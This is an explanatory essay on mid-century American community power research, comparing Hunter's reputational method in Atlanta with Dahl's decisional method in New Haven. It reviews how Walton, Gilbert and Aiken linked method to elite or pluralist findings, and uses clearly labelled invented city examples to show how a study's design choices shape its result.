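# How the Method of Measurement Shaped Findings on Community Power

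## How did researchers measure power in a town, and what did they mean by elite and pluralist?

Community power studies are American social research, mostly from the 1950s to the 1970s, on who holds power in towns and cities. A sociologist or political scientist would pick a city and use interviews, records and newspapers to try to establish who got their way there.

The two best-known studies reached opposite conclusions. In *Community Power Structure* (1953), the sociologist Floyd Hunter described Atlanta, Georgia, as a city where a small, stable group at the top of society made policy out of public view. In *Who Governs?* (1961), the political scientist Robert Dahl found no such group in New Haven, Connecticut. Different people prevailed on different questions there, and elected politicians had more influence than businessmen. Each book had many followers, and reviewers who later compared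 dozens of studies noticed that the two camps kept disagreeing in much the same way.

Hunter and Dahl may have reached different conclusions partly because they measured power by different procedures, though Atlanta and New Haven may also have differed. Researchers can't observe power directly, as they can a vote or a tax bill. They have to choose an indicator, something observable that stands for power, and two indicators may identify different people as powerful.

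### Hunter in Atlanta: asking who has power

Hunter came to sociology from social work. According to the sociologist G. William Domhoff in *Atlanta*, an essay defending Hunter, he had headed a neighborhood agency in Atlanta. He lost the post in 1948, after he let Henry Wallace, the Progressive Party's presidential candidate, use a room there for a speech against segregation. Hunter returned to Atlanta for his doctoral research to find out who was behind the city's important policies, a question he had from his years at the agency. Those policies seemed to appear suddenly, and most citizens could not tell who had thought of them or who backed them.

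In his procedure, which became known as the reputational method, researchers identify the powerful by asking informants whom they consider powerful. Rice (1982), in *Who Rules in Local Communities*, cites the common-sense assumption behind the method, that anyone who wants to know who runs a city should ask the people who ought to know.

Hunter began with four lists, which together held 175 names. The Chamber of Commerce listed business leaders, the League of Women Voters listed government officials, the Community Council listed civic leaders, and newspapermen and other prominent citizens listed "society" leaders. He then asked 14 judges, most of them upper-middle-class professionals who knew the city well, to pick the top ten leaders, and he kept the 40 people with the most votes.

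Next he tried to interview all 40, and reached 27. He asked them who the most important leaders in the city were, how well they knew the other people on the list, and which two issues mattered most in Atlanta. They could also name people the judges had not chosen. Only five of these people received four or more nominations, and Hunter added them to his list. He put most of the same questions to 34 leaders of the black community and to 14 planners and welfare workers. He then had a ranking of leaders by reputation and a map of who knew each other, did business together and worked together on policy.

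Domhoff reports that most of the people Hunter interviewed believed that only a few men held real power, and that most of these were owners, top executives and corporate lawyers of the largest banks, department stores and other businesses. The men lived in the same neighborhood, belonged to the same clubs and sat on one another's boards. A majority of them called the chairman of Coca-Cola the most important leader in Atlanta, yet 21 of the 27 would have chosen the chairman of the power company to head a new policy committee. The Coca-Cola chairman was busy with state and national affairs and left most local matters to his vice presidents and lawyers.

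The leaders also agreed on the agenda. Of the 26 who answered the question about the main issues, 23 named a growth plan for the city from an association of downtown businesses. A highway and traffic plan, also from a business group, came second with nine votes. The planners and welfare workers named housing and slum improvement as often as the growth plan, and the black leaders cared most about schools and housing.

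Hunter could now explain where the sudden policies came from. An idea usually started in conversation among friends, at lunch or in a club. If it seemed sound, they tried it out on other circles of businessmen, adjusted it, and took it to one of two private discussion groups, the "49 club" and the "101 club". They then set up a committee and considered who should present the proposal in public, and a background story might appear in the newspaper. The group could still drop the idea at this stage, and often did if it expected resistance. The Chamber of Commerce or a civic organization announced the proposal only when everything was in place, and lesser officials and associations carried it out.

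He concluded that a top group of policy-makers, most of them businessmen, set the city's policy and that a lower tier carried it out. He hedged this more than his reputation suggests. He presented his leaders as a sample from the center of power, without claiming to have found everyone there. He also doubted that power in a city of Atlanta's size formed a single neat pyramid, and preferred to speak of several "pyramids of power". Domhoff reads these as overlapping "crowds" within the downtown business community, where the banking crowd might lead on one matter and the utility crowd on another.

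### Dahl in New Haven: tracing who prevailed

Dahl opened *Who Governs?* by asking who governs a democracy in which the resources people use to influence one another are very unequal. In New Haven, nearly every adult could vote, parties competed, and elections were honest for practical purposes. But in 1957 the fifty largest property owners, fewer than one taxpayer in 1,600, held nearly a third of the assessed value of all real estate in the city. In 1949 one family in forty had an income of $10,000 or more, and over one in five had less than $1,000.

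He broke the question into smaller ones that he could answer with evidence. Do people who have more of one resource also have more of the others? Do the same people make the decisions on different kinds of issues? Do the leaders form a ruling group, or do they divide and bargain?

Dahl identified the powerful by reconstructing particular decisions and recording who prevailed, an approach that became known as the decisional method. He first chose decisions from three "issue-areas", which were party nominations for public office, urban redevelopment and public education. Nelson Polsby, a political scientist and Dahl's student, later set out criteria for recognizing a key issue. According to Rice, these were how the outcome affects people, how many kinds of community resources it distributes and in what amounts, and how drastically it changes the existing distribution.

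The second step was to reconstruct how each issue was settled. The researcher divided the process into stages and looked at what people actually did at each one. Dahl used interviews, official records, newspapers and direct observation, according to Hoffmann-Lange (2018) in *Methods of Elite Identification*. *Democracy's Power Structure*, a review of Dahl's book, describes the core of the research as the attempt to identify everyone who took part in decisions in the three areas between 1955 and 1959.

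Dahl then counted people as having direct influence if they successfully initiated or vetoed a policy proposal. A party worker of modest means who got a proposal adopted therefore scored higher on that decision than a rich man who took no part in it.

By this count, 50 people qualified as leaders and 1,063 as "subleaders," who had taken part with less effect. Both groups were strikingly specialized. According to Hoffmann-Lange's summary, only 32 of the subleaders, about 3 percent, had been active in more than one area. Among the 50 leaders, three had initiated or vetoed policies in more than one area, 20 had prevailed on more than one decision in a single area, and 27 had prevailed on just one decision.

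Dahl also checked whether the leaders came from the upper class or from big business. He listed 231 "social notables", from families that had attended the city's debutante ball in certain years of the 1950s. He also listed 238 "economic notables", who were heads of the firms with the most property in the city, large individual property owners, bank directors, and people who sat on several company boards. Domhoff reports in *Who Really Ruled in Dahl's New Haven?* that only 24 people were on both lists. Eleven of the 50 leaders were on at least one list.

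In *Who Governs?*, Dahl explained the result historically. He argued that before 1840 a tiny patrician elite held social standing, education, wealth and office all at once. Industrialists then took over the wealth. Later, politicians from immigrant families, who had little money or social standing, won office because they were popular with voters. Inequality persisted, but no group was still ahead in every resource, a pattern Dahl called "dispersed inequalities".

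He did not conclude that the people ruled. Very few citizens had much direct influence on any decision. Most had a moderate indirect influence, because elected leaders kept voters' real or imagined preferences in mind, and leaders in turn shaped those preferences. What remained was to say how the leaders of different areas coordinated with one another, and Dahl considered five possible patterns:

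- "Covert integration" by economic notables, in which wealthy private citizens settle policy among themselves behind the scenes.
- An executive-centered coalition, which an elected chief executive holds together.
- A coalition of chieftains, who coordinate by negotiation and trade favors.
- Independent sovereignties, each of which controls its own area and leaves the others alone.
- Rival sovereignties, which fight their conflicts out through votes, courts or elections.

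He rejected the first for New Haven. None of the fifty prominent participants he interviewed had even hinted at a secret group, and several years of investigation had turned up no trace of one. He found the other four at different times or in different parts of the city's politics. Independent sovereignties prevailed before 1953. A coalition of chieftains followed briefly, and then Mayor Richard Lee built an executive-centered coalition. The political parties fought each other throughout. In Domhoff's summary of Dahl's view, businessmen could often block a proposal that hurt their economic interests, but they seldom started anything themselves. The mayor and his aides started programs and then persuaded business, Yale University and the public to support them.

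### Listing who holds the top posts

In a third procedure, the positional method, researchers identify the powerful by listing who holds the top formal posts. As Hoffmann-Lange describes it, the researcher decides roughly how many people to include, chooses the sectors of society that matter, picks the most important organizations in each, and records who holds their highest positions. C. Wright Mills, a sociologist, used the method in *The Power Elite* (1956) to argue that the heads of large corporations, the executive branch and the military formed one interlocking group at the top of American society. Scholars who expect power to be dispersed also use it. It is most common in national studies, where the lists can be very long; a German study of 1995 covered 3,941 post-holders in 14 sectors. In city studies, researchers more often used it to draw up a starting list, as Dahl did with his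 economic notables. Domhoff, in *Power Structure Research and the Hope for Democracy*, reduces the three methods to three questions: who sits in the positions of authority, who stands out in the nominations, and who wins when people propose or veto a policy.

### What the two findings mean

An elite finding is the conclusion that a small, cohesive group dominates most important matters, and a pluralist finding is that different people prevail on different issues and no single group dominates.

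Hunter, who found an elite, and Dahl, who found pluralism, both described cities in which a tiny fraction of the population had most of the direct influence. Hunter's list ended with 45 names and Dahl's with 50, and New Haven, the city Dahl studied, had about 160,000 inhabitants. They differed on whether the same people prevailed from one issue to the next, whether those people agreed with one another, and whether their influence came from business position or from votes and office. Robert Presthus, who tried to reconcile the two camps, wrote in a passage quoted by Rice that sociologists found monopoly and called it elitism, while political scientists found oligopoly and gave it the more flattering name of pluralism.

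"Elite" and "pluralist" are therefore better understood as the ends of a scale. Hunter's Atlanta, with its several crowds, falls somewhat short of the elite end, and Dahl's New Haven under Mayor Lee falls short of the pluralist end. Rice reports that A. M. Rose proposed ranking cities along such an "elitist-pluralist continuum".

"Pluralist" is also ambiguous. The encyclopedia entry *Community Power Studies* points out that researchers have tended in practice to call a city pluralist whenever they found no small, cohesive elite in control of it. Dahl also defended the classic form of a stronger claim, that politics is open enough for any group with an intense enough concern to influence decisions. A city could meet the weaker definition without meeting the stronger one if several groups shared power and shut everyone else out.

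A comparative review codes many earlier community studies and relates their findings to their methods and settings. Two categories are too few for this purpose, and a common scheme has four. In a pyramidal structure, one cohesive group leads on most matters, which is the same as the elite finding. In a factional structure, two or more lasting groups compete for control. In a coalitional structure, leadership changes with the issue as interested people and groups form and dissolve alliances. An amorphous structure has no persistent pattern of leadership. The last three are pluralist only in the weak sense.

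Dahl's five patterns fit this scheme loosely. Covert rule by economic notables is clearly pyramidal, and two parties that fight at every election are factional. The executive-centered coalition is harder to place. Dahl says it contains a sizable amount of hierarchy, and in the extreme case the chief executive is the only leader with great influence in all the allied groups. Coders might therefore disagree about whether it is a pyramid or a coalition. Dahl himself had no doubt that it was a coalition, because the executive drew much of his strength from office and from the voters, and the coalition could dissolve when he failed to hold it together.

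### Two disciplines and what they had at stake

Researchers' choice of method largely followed their discipline. Domhoff writes that sociologists adopted Hunter's procedure and refined it in dozens of cities, while political scientists, who until then had enjoyed a near monopoly on the study of government, doubted his conclusion and traced decisions in the cities near their own universities. The literature grew quickly, and a 1972 bibliography included abstracts of over 300 articles. There were exceptions on both sides, but the association between discipline and method was strong enough to affect what the methods were called. Rice lists "sociological approach" and "elitist approach" among the names for the reputational method, and he presents the decisional method as "the pluralist alternative". Such labels combine a discipline, a procedure and a conclusion, and anyone asking whether one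 of these causes another has to separate them.

The debate was heated because it concerned more than local government. If Hunter was right and Atlanta was typical, elections decided little, and officials often announced policies that others had made. Domhoff stresses that Hunter and Mills both believed a more equal and participatory society was possible and thought the elites they described stood in its way. Dahl's New Haven offered a more hopeful view, in which many people could use their votes to counter the wealth of a few. In the pluralist account, as *Through a Glass Darkly* (Stone, 2009) describes it, the danger was that spreading power among so many people might leave a city unable to act. Dahl argued in *Who Governs?* that if politicians merely serve an upper class, reform has to wait for slow economic change or a revolution, whereas a reforming coalition that can win an election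 can also take over the government and use it.

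## What did the comparative reviews find?

By the mid-1960s, researchers had studied enough towns that reviewers could tally results across them rather than argue about Atlanta and New Haven. Rice mentions reputational studies of Baton Rouge, Ypsilanti, Seattle and Dallas, and lists ten researchers or teams who traced decisions instead. Most of these studies covered a single place, so later reviewers had to make the comparisons.

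For each study, the reviewer records the author's discipline, the method, and the kind of power structure the author reported. The reviewer then cross-tabulates two of these, for example with methods in the rows and findings in the columns. If method and finding were unrelated, pyramidal results would make up about the same share of every row. A much higher share among the reputational studies would mean that the two are associated. The association could be a method effect, in which part of a result comes from the measuring procedure and not from the town. It could also arise because reputational researchers tended to pick towns that really had elites, and the table alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

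The coding takes judgment. One example is a study of two small Ohio towns that the rural sociologists Given and Mitchell published in 1971, too late for the reviews of the 1960s to include. In the town they call Riverview, nine judges named people who could make things happen or stop them from happening. Given and Mitchell interviewed 18 of the people whom at least two judges had named, and asked them who had general influence in the community. Six people got four or more mentions, and the most prominent got 13. The researchers then found that all six held a senior position or a board seat at a bank, a local business or the hospital.

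A reviewer could easily identify the study's discipline. The method is mainly reputational, but the search for posts is closer to the positional method, so the reviewer has to choose between "reputational" and "combined". The finding is even harder to classify. Six people with overlapping board seats could be the top of a pyramid, but a list of seats doesn't show whether they led on most matters or agreed with one another. Every number in the reviews depends on dozens of such decisions, and later critics disputed some of them.

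### Walton's two papers of 1966

Later writers cite the sociologist John Walton's *Substance and Artifact* more often than any other review for the link between method and finding. The title refers to two possibilities when a researcher reports an elite. The elite may be a fact about the town (substance) or a product of the research procedure (artifact).

Walton reviewed 33 studies of 55 communities, according to Given and Mitchell. The numbers differ because one study can cover several towns, as Given and Mitchell's did. If a researcher uses the same method in three towns and finds an elite in each, a reviewer who counts studies records one case, while a reviewer who counts communities records three, even though the three results share an author, a questionnaire and probably a set of expectations.

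He sorted the results into the four types introduced earlier, from pyramidal to amorphous, a scheme that Rikki Abzug credits to him in a chapter of Cnaan and Milofsky (2008), *Handbook of Community Movements and Local Organizations*. He also grouped the methods into a few categories, and the reputational category covered more than one procedure. Rice distinguishes a one-step version, in which informants list the leaders, from a two-step version like Hunter's, in which a panel chooses from a list that others have compiled. The two versions could well give different results, because a panel that works from a prepared list has less chance to name someone unexpected.

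Dickens, Lacy and colleagues at the University of Kansas (1976) summarize Walton's findings, without the counts, in *Interdisciplinary Variations in the Perception of Power*. Researchers who looked for power by reputation usually found a clique or an elite, while those who asked who made the crucial decisions found dispersed power. The Kansas researchers add that a method will probably reveal the pattern linked to it, whatever the actual distribution of power in the town. A cross-tabulation of published studies can't establish this, because it records only what each researcher reported and has no separate measure of how power was actually distributed.

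Rice quotes Walton's other 1966 paper, *Discipline, Method and Community Power*, as arguing that an investigator's discipline tends to determine the method, which in turn tends to determine the resulting picture of power.

Dickens and colleagues suggest that sociologists favor asking informants who the powerful are because they think of a community as a lasting set of institutions, and so expect to find a lasting structure of power underneath it. Political scientists more often see influence as something people gain and lose, so they are more inclined to study particular decisions. The researchers also gave members of both disciplines a questionnaire that measured how elitist or pluralist their view of power was, and the sociologists scored closer to the elitist end. But Dickens and colleagues name many sociologists who leaned toward pluralism, including Talcott Parsons, Daniel Bell and Seymour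 Martin Lipset.

If discipline affects findings only through the choice of method, as in Walton's chain, findings should differ less between disciplines than between methods. Suppose, using invented figures, that 80 percent of sociologists and 20 percent of political scientists use the reputational method, and that 70 percent of reputational studies and 30 percent of all others find a pyramid. Sociologists would then find a pyramid in 62 percent of their studies (0.8 × 70 plus 0.2 × 30), and political scientists in 38 percent. The methods differ by 40 points but the disciplines by only 24, because some people in each discipline use the other one's method. A reviewer who found a wider gap between the disciplines would need another explanation. For instance, sociologists might choose different towns or interpret the same evidence differently.

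Later writers often stated the conclusion more strongly than Walton had. Walton wrote that a researcher's discipline "tends to determine" the method, which in turn "tends to determine" the findings. In Abzug's chapter, which cites him for the point, the ideological positions of the two camps "dictated their methods", and the methods then determined the findings. This version substitutes politics for discipline and drops the qualifier "tends to". Rice quotes Murray Stedman, who called the relationship between methodology and findings "very high".

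### Gilbert's 166 communities

Claire Gilbert, a researcher at Hunter College, assembled a much larger collection in the late 1960s. Her coded data, which cover 166 communities in the United States, are still available from a social science archive as Gilbert (2008), *Comparative Study of Community Power Research, 1920-1964*. The archive's description also mentions 166 studies, but it lists the number of communities in each study as a separate variable, and Gilbert used "166 communities" in the title of a 1967 paper.

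One strength of Gilbert's collection is that it begins more than thirty years before Hunter's book, so it can include researchers who were not taking sides for or against him. Another is how much she recorded about the research itself. She coded the main techniques of data collection, the model of power behind the study, the number and scope of the issues examined, how rigorous the theory was, and whether someone else could repeat the work. She also coded the researchers' sex, the institutions where they had studied, and why they did the research.

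Gilbert then added facts about the towns. Some were political, such as the form of local government, the electoral system and the dominant party. Others came from the census and covered population size and growth, incomes, age, race and the share of foreign-born residents. Walton had asked whether the studies' findings were related to their methods. Gilbert's variables allow researchers to check whether that relationship still holds among towns of similar size or wealth. But dividing the 166 cases by method, discipline, size, region and form of government would leave only a town or two in some groups.

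Dickens and colleagues report that Gilbert's 1968 findings on the basic association were similar to those of Michael Aiken, who studied a smaller sample. They give Aiken's result as a number.

### How strong is the association?

Aiken (1970) analyzed 57 studies by sociologists and political scientists. According to Dickens and colleagues, he found that sociologists strongly tended to use only the reputational method. The correlation between using only that method and finding a pyramidal structure was .38. A correlation of 0 would mean no association, and 1 would mean that every study using only the reputational method found a pyramid and no other study did.

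The table below shows what Aiken's correlation of .38 could look like in a set of 57 studies. The counts are hypothetical, chosen to produce that correlation.

| Method | Pyramidal | Not pyramidal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputational only | 18 (75%) | 6 (25%) | 24 |
| Anything else | 12 (36%) | 21 (64%) | 33 |
| Total | 30 (53%) | 27 (47%) | 57 |

The correlation is .38. Its numerator is the product of the two cells that fit the pattern (18 × 21 = 378) minus the product of the two that don't (6 × 12 = 72), which is 306. Its denominator is the square root of the product of the four totals (24 × 33 × 30 × 27), which is about 801.

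In this version a reputational study is about twice as likely as any other to report a pyramid. If method and finding were unrelated, we would expect about 13 of the 24 reputational studies to report one, but 18 did. Yet 18 of the 57 studies, nearly a third, are exceptions: six used only the reputational method and found no pyramid, and twelve used something else and found one. Someone guessing each finding without knowing the method would do best to say "pyramidal" every time, and would be right 30 times out of 57. Knowing the method would raise that to 39, which is a real improvement, but "very high" overstates it.

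Other tables give the same correlation and look quite different:

| Hypothetical version | Pyramidal, reputational only | Pyramidal, anything else | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (the table above) | 18 of 24 (75%) | 12 of 33 (36%) | 18 |
| B | 18 of 40 (45%) | 1 of 17 (6%) | 23 |
| C | 16 of 17 (94%) | 22 of 40 (55%) | 23 |

In version B, researchers who relied on reputation found a pyramid less than half the time. The association arises because other researchers almost never found one, and a reader might suspect that the other methods missed elites. In version C, the reputational researchers nearly always found a pyramid, but so did more than half of the others, which would suggest that elites were common and that the reputational method exaggerated how common. A correlation of .38 is compatible with both versions. It shows the direction and rough strength of the association, but readers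 need the counts to see which method differs from the rest.

Aiken compared studies that used only the reputational method with all the others, which can include studies that combined it with another method. The comparison therefore does not cleanly separate Hunter's procedure from Dahl's. If the combined studies gave intermediate results, a comparison of purely reputational with purely decisional studies would show a wider gap.

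Finally, 57 studies is a small sample. If they were independent and drawn at random, the usual 95 percent interval for the association would run from about .13, which is weak, to about .58, which is fairly strong. But researchers chose their own towns, and some worked together or learned from the same teachers, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

### Curtis and Petras, and Walton again

James Curtis and John Petras (1970) surveyed the whole literature, which by then contained well over six hundred items, most of them by political scientists and sociologists. Only a small part of it could be cross-tabulated, because hundreds of the items were critiques of method, attempts to refine concepts, commentaries, or studies of some narrower aspect of local politics. They counted just over eighty systematic attempts to describe the overall structure of power in particular communities, and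 focused mainly on these.

Danzger, whom Given and Mitchell cite, recorded more than 559 studies of community power structure. His total is presumably larger than the count of about eighty because he used a broader definition of a study. A review that compares methods with findings can only use research that has a finding about the town as a whole. Walton's 33 studies seem a respectable share of the eighty or so, though some of those probably appeared after he finished.

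Curtis and Petras approached the material through the sociology of knowledge, the study of how people's social position and training affect what they accept as true. This approach treats the community researchers themselves as subjects. If two groups of trained observers keep reaching different conclusions, one can ask where they trained and whom they read, as well as what their towns were like. Curtis and Petras also proposed procedures for research in this and other fields with what they called "chronic controversies". They evidently did not expect more case studies alone to settle the controversy over community power.

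Walton returned to the subject the same year with *A Systematic Survey of Community Power Research*, a chapter in a collection Aiken edited with Paul Mott. However, Dickens and colleagues still cited the 1966 work six years later for the link between method and finding.

### Where the reviews agree

The table compares the reviews. The last column lists the accounts each row is based on, and a dash means that those accounts give no figure or result.

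| Review | Studies | Communities | Method and finding | Discipline | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walton, 1966 (both papers) | 33 | 55 | Reputational studies usually report an elite, decisional studies dispersed power | Discipline tends to determine method | Given and Mitchell; Dickens and colleagues; Rice |
| Gilbert, late 1960s | – | 166 | Similar to Aiken | Similar to Aiken | Gilbert; Dickens and colleagues |
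| Aiken, 1970 | 57 | – | Correlation of .38 between using only the reputational method and finding a pyramid | Sociologists strongly inclined to use only the reputational method | Dickens and colleagues |
| Curtis and Petras, 1970 | More than 80 | – | – | – | Curtis and Petras |

Walton, Gilbert and Aiken agree that sociologists tended to use the reputational method, and that studies using it reported a single dominant group more often than other studies did. Dickens and colleagues mention one dissenter, Terry Clark, who held in 1968 that neither discipline nor method was related to the findings.

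Agreement among these three reviews is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent surveys would be, because the reviews drew on the same limited literature. If there were not many more studies than the eighty or so that Curtis and Petras counted, Walton's 33 and Aiken's 57 must have overlapped, and Gilbert's collection probably includes many of the same towns. The agreement does show that different reviewers, using different coding schemes, could find the same pattern in much the same body of work. If Aiken's correlation is a fair guide to its strength, the pattern had many exceptions. Under any of the three versions above, at least 18 of his 57 studies would have gone against it.

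## How can a method produce its own answer?

An association between method and finding doesn't explain how a procedure could push a study toward one result. In *Studying Power*, Scott (2012) accepts that each tradition of power research has its preferred methods, but he thinks it is an overstatement to say that the starting point determines the conclusion. If he is right, the method's influence comes from particular steps in a study, many of which the researcher could have taken differently. These steps are easiest to see in an invented city, where we can know exactly who did what.

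### An invented city, read twice

Suppose four issues come up in this city over a few years: party nominations for mayor, the school budget, downtown redevelopment and a new hospital. Each has five decisive participants. The mayor is decisive on nominations and redevelopment, a banker is decisive on redevelopment and the hospital, and everyone else is decisive on one issue only. So 18 people fill the 20 places, and two of them, or 11 percent, are decisive on more than one issue. A researcher using the decisional method would probably report a pluralist finding.

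Another researcher asks ten judges to name five leaders each. Six people receive 36 of the 50 nominations, or 72 percent, with individual totals of 8, 7, 6, 5, 5 and 5. The other 14 nominations are scattered over ten people, none of whom gets more than two. The six include the mayor and the banker, along with two businessmen who were decisive on redevelopment. The other two, a newspaper publisher and a retired manufacturer, had no decisive part in any of the four issues. All six know one another well from the same club, and the result looks like evidence of an elite.

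Both researchers studied the same city, and neither made an error. But each made several choices before collecting any data, and critics of both methods have argued about nearly all of those choices.

### The question and the judges

In 1954 the political scientists Victor Jones and Herbert Kaufman objected that Hunter asked about a city's power elite as if he already knew it had one. According to Rice, they also thought he had failed to show that Atlanta would have been run differently without that elite. Judges who have to name five leaders will name five, even if they think leadership depends on the issue.

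The defense is that judges can name different people. In the invented city, ten judges with five names each could have named 50 different people, and a researcher would have had trouble finding an elite. The question makes researchers more likely to find an elite but doesn't guarantee that they will.

The number of names each judge gives also limits the share of nominations that a few people can receive. If the judges had named ten leaders each, there would have been 100 nominations. Even if every judge had named the same six people, those six would have received only 60 percent of the nominations, so a share of 72 percent would have been impossible. Such shares therefore mean little unless the researcher reports how many names each judge could give.

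Dahl's student Nelson Polsby asked how a researcher could know that the judges shared a standard of "topness" with one another and with Hunter, or that they were right. According to Scott, Hunter wanted his panel to represent Atlanta by religion, sex, age and ethnicity, and to include business and the professions, but he did not try to include other occupations. No black leaders appeared on the resulting list. Hunter suspected that his informants could not or would not recognize the black people who had gained power, so he studied the city's black leaders separately. He noticed that error, but a researcher might miss a similar one about union officials, for example.

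The best evidence against this worry comes from Robert Schulze's study of a city he called Cibola. Erickson's 1961 doctoral thesis, *The Reputational Technique in a Cross-Community Perspective*, reports that Schulze asked three groups to name leaders: the heads of the largest firms and banks, the heads of voluntary associations, and the people those heads had named. All three groups chose largely the same people, so the list seems unlikely to reflect one panel's quirks. It could still reflect an outlook that prominent people shared, since all three groups were prominent.

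A researcher can also work without a panel. A manual in the Grazian Archive suggests beginning with someone like a hotel manager, asking which local organizations get things done, and then following the referrals. The result may depend on who is asked first, and people unknown to any organization's officers will be hard to reach.

### Where the list stops

Polsby also asked how many "top leaders" a city has and what separates them from everyone else. Hunter kept 40, a limit Scott calls arbitrary. Charles Bonjean, who tried to repair the method, warned in 1963 that a researcher can err by closing the list before all the leaders are on it or by including people who don't lead.

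The invented city shows how much can depend on this. Suppose four of the ten minor names received two nominations each, the other six received one each, and none of these ten people knows any of the other leaders well.

| Who counts as a leader | Leaders | Share of nominations | Pairs who know each other well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven or more nominations | 2 | 30% | 1 of 1 |
| Five or more | 6 | 72% | 15 of 15 |
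| Two or more | 10 | 88% | 15 of 45 |
| One or more | 16 | 100% | 15 of 120 |

The same answers from the judges can produce different findings, depending on the cut-off the researcher chooses. If a leader must be named by at least five judges, there are six leaders, all close acquaintances. If one judge is enough, there are 16, and only one pair in eight know each other well. Only the higher cut-off produces the small, cohesive group that an elite finding requires.

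A researcher can defend some cut-offs better than others. In this city the votes drop from five to two, so a cut-off anywhere in that gap gives the same six people. There may have been a similar break in Atlanta. Angeles, in *In Search of Leadership in Morong, Rizal*, notes that Hunter's leaders largely agreed about the top names on the list of 40, but not about the names they added themselves. Bonjean had everyone on the final list choose and rank its most influential members, which he claimed made an arbitrary cut-off unnecessary. Erickson, however, found that many leaders would happily name the ten most influential people but disliked ranking them, and his project stopped requiring it.

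Even a well-chosen list doesn't show whether the people on it work together. The political scientist Raymond Wolfinger, another of Dahl's students and allies, pointed out that highly ranked leaders could be enemies. Hunter had at least asked his leaders how well they knew one another, so this criticism applies more strongly to later researchers who collected only the votes.

### Influence in general, or influence over something

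Wolfinger's best-known criticism, made in 1960, concerned scope, his term for the matters over which a person has power. A school superintendent's power, for example, mainly covers public education. A judge who names the superintendent as a leader may be thinking only of a recent fight over schools, and the researcher cannot tell. Someone with influence over one current issue then appears on the list as a person with influence over everything.

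Dahl complained in 1958 that neither Hunter nor Mills had seriously examined a range of specific cases. Domhoff replies on his website, Who Rules America, that Hunter did ask all his informants to name two major issues. This answers only part of Dahl's complaint, because informants can name the major issues without saying who prevailed on each.

Erickson tested the criticism in six cities, four in the southwestern United States and two across the border in Mexico. Early in the interview, local leaders said whom they would choose to decide on a major hospital project. Later they picked the ten most influential people in the city from a prepared list, to which they could add names. If influence were strictly limited in scope, the leaders should have named different people in answer to the two questions.

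Asking who had general influence and asking who would be chosen for the hospital project often produced the same names. In San Diego, 9 of the 11 people with the most votes for general influence were also among the top choices for the project. In Tucson only 4 of 10 were, but there were 106 names in all, so chance alone would have produced an overlap of about one. Across the six cities, 40 of the 65 top names appeared on both lists. Erickson concluded that general influence exists and extends across many kinds of issues.

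The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. Both answers came from the same people in the same interview, and the hospital question asked for a group of leaders "whom nearly everyone would accept." A respondent could easily take this as a request for the city's most prominent people, regardless of what those people knew about hospitals. The question also did not ask who had made any decisions about a hospital. Erickson's result does count against the strongest form of Wolfinger's claim, that a general reputation tells us nothing about particular issues. But even with a question that favored overlap, 25 of the 65 leading names did not recur, which means many leaders could still have been specialists.

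Knoke (1998) writes in *Who Steals my Purse Steals Trash* that researchers who collect influence ratings typically assume the ratings form a single ranking from low to high. Under that assumption, someone with great influence on a few issues can only appear to have moderate influence across all issues.

### Reputation mistaken for influence

A complete, well-ranked list of reputations can still be wrong about power. The first criticism in Michael Aiken and Paul Mott's 1970 collection is that the method measures opinions about power, and people may confuse power with status. Erickson quotes Polsby's suspicion that researchers were really finding "letterhead names" and "old civic war horses," well-known people whom nobody needs to persuade. The retired manufacturer in the invented city would receive the same nominations whether he was one of these people or someone the others consulted before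 every major decision.

The sociologist William D'Antonio and Erickson answered the critics in 1962, after studying two cities on the Mexican border over five years. According to Rice, they said that the technique seemed to measure general influence, that it was highly reliable, and that it was no surprise if people of high status also had influence. They added that Dahl and the other critics had not proved their own argument with data.

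Erickson's thesis contains an earlier test of reliability, in El Paso. A 1954–55 study had produced separate lists of people influential in business and in politics. Erickson compared these lists with the 1958 votes for general influence. For the 34 people he could compare, the two earlier lists together accounted for 47 percent of the variation in the 1958 votes. Seven of the 11 people with the most votes in 1958 had also ranked high in the earlier study.

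To get these figures, however, Erickson left out 45 of the 79 people on the lists, because they had retired from public life or because nobody had named them in both periods. One was a county judge who had since lost an election, the kind of case a test of stability should include. Erickson therefore showed that people who stayed on the lists kept roughly their old places, but he showed much less about how many stayed. He also cites a study by Donald Olmsted, who found substantial differences between panels of leading citizens named in 1943 and 1949.

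The El Paso figures also bear on Wolfinger's point about scope. Among the 34 people, influence in business and influence in politics were almost unrelated, with a correlation of –.10. The 1958 votes for general influence correlated .58 with the business list and only .30 with the political one. Erickson took the fact that both lists contributed as support for a general kind of influence. It is equally plausible that people asked about influence in general thought mostly of businessmen. The –.10 is weak evidence because Erickson included only people on at least one of the old lists, which pushes the correlation down. But the gap between .58 and .30 is what Wolfinger would have expected if judges had an unstated scope in mind.

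Reliability doesn't fully answer the critics, because judges can give the same wrong answer every few years, particularly if they read the same newspapers. The sociologist William Gamson offered a different defense after studying 54 New England communities. He argued that reputation is worth measuring for its own sake because it is a resource that lets people persuade others on many matters. He accepted that the method measures reputation and gives no direct evidence of how people use it. Wolfinger had titled his 1962 attack on the method *A Plea for a Decent Burial*, and Gamson answered that a "decent convalescence" would be more fitting. Gamson's argument supports keeping the method, but researchers who use it to find out who governs a city need further evidence.

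### Which decisions count

The decisional method avoids relying on secondhand opinion, but the researcher has to choose which decisions to study. Aiken and Mott asked which issues matter most to a community, what period they should come from, how to sample them, and at what point an issue becomes a decision. Rice lists Thomas Anton among several others who made similar criticisms. Anton's *Power, Pluralism, and Local Politics* (1963) connected the dispute to a difference in assumptions. Reputational researchers treated the city as a system of roles in which some people set policy, while pluralists treated it as a collection of individuals and tried to measure how much power each one held. Pluralists' findings about who has power therefore depend heavily on which decisions they count.

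Suppose two more issues arose in the invented city during the same years, a highway route and a downtown parking garage. The mayor, the banker and the two businessmen, four of the five people who were decisive on redevelopment, were also decisive on both of these issues. One new person joined them on each. A researcher with time for only four issues has to choose which ones to study.

| Issues studied | People in 20 places | Decisive on more than one issue | Places held by these people |
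|---|---|---|---|
| Nominations, schools, redevelopment, hospital | 18 | 2 (11%) | 4 |
| Schools, redevelopment, highway, hospital | 15 | 4 (27%) | 9 |
| Redevelopment, highway, garage, hospital | 11 | 4 (36%) | 13 |

In the last version, four people hold nearly two-thirds of the decisive places, and the banker is decisive every time. A researcher using Dahl's method could reasonably call this an elite, even though the same method had just produced a pluralist finding in the same city.

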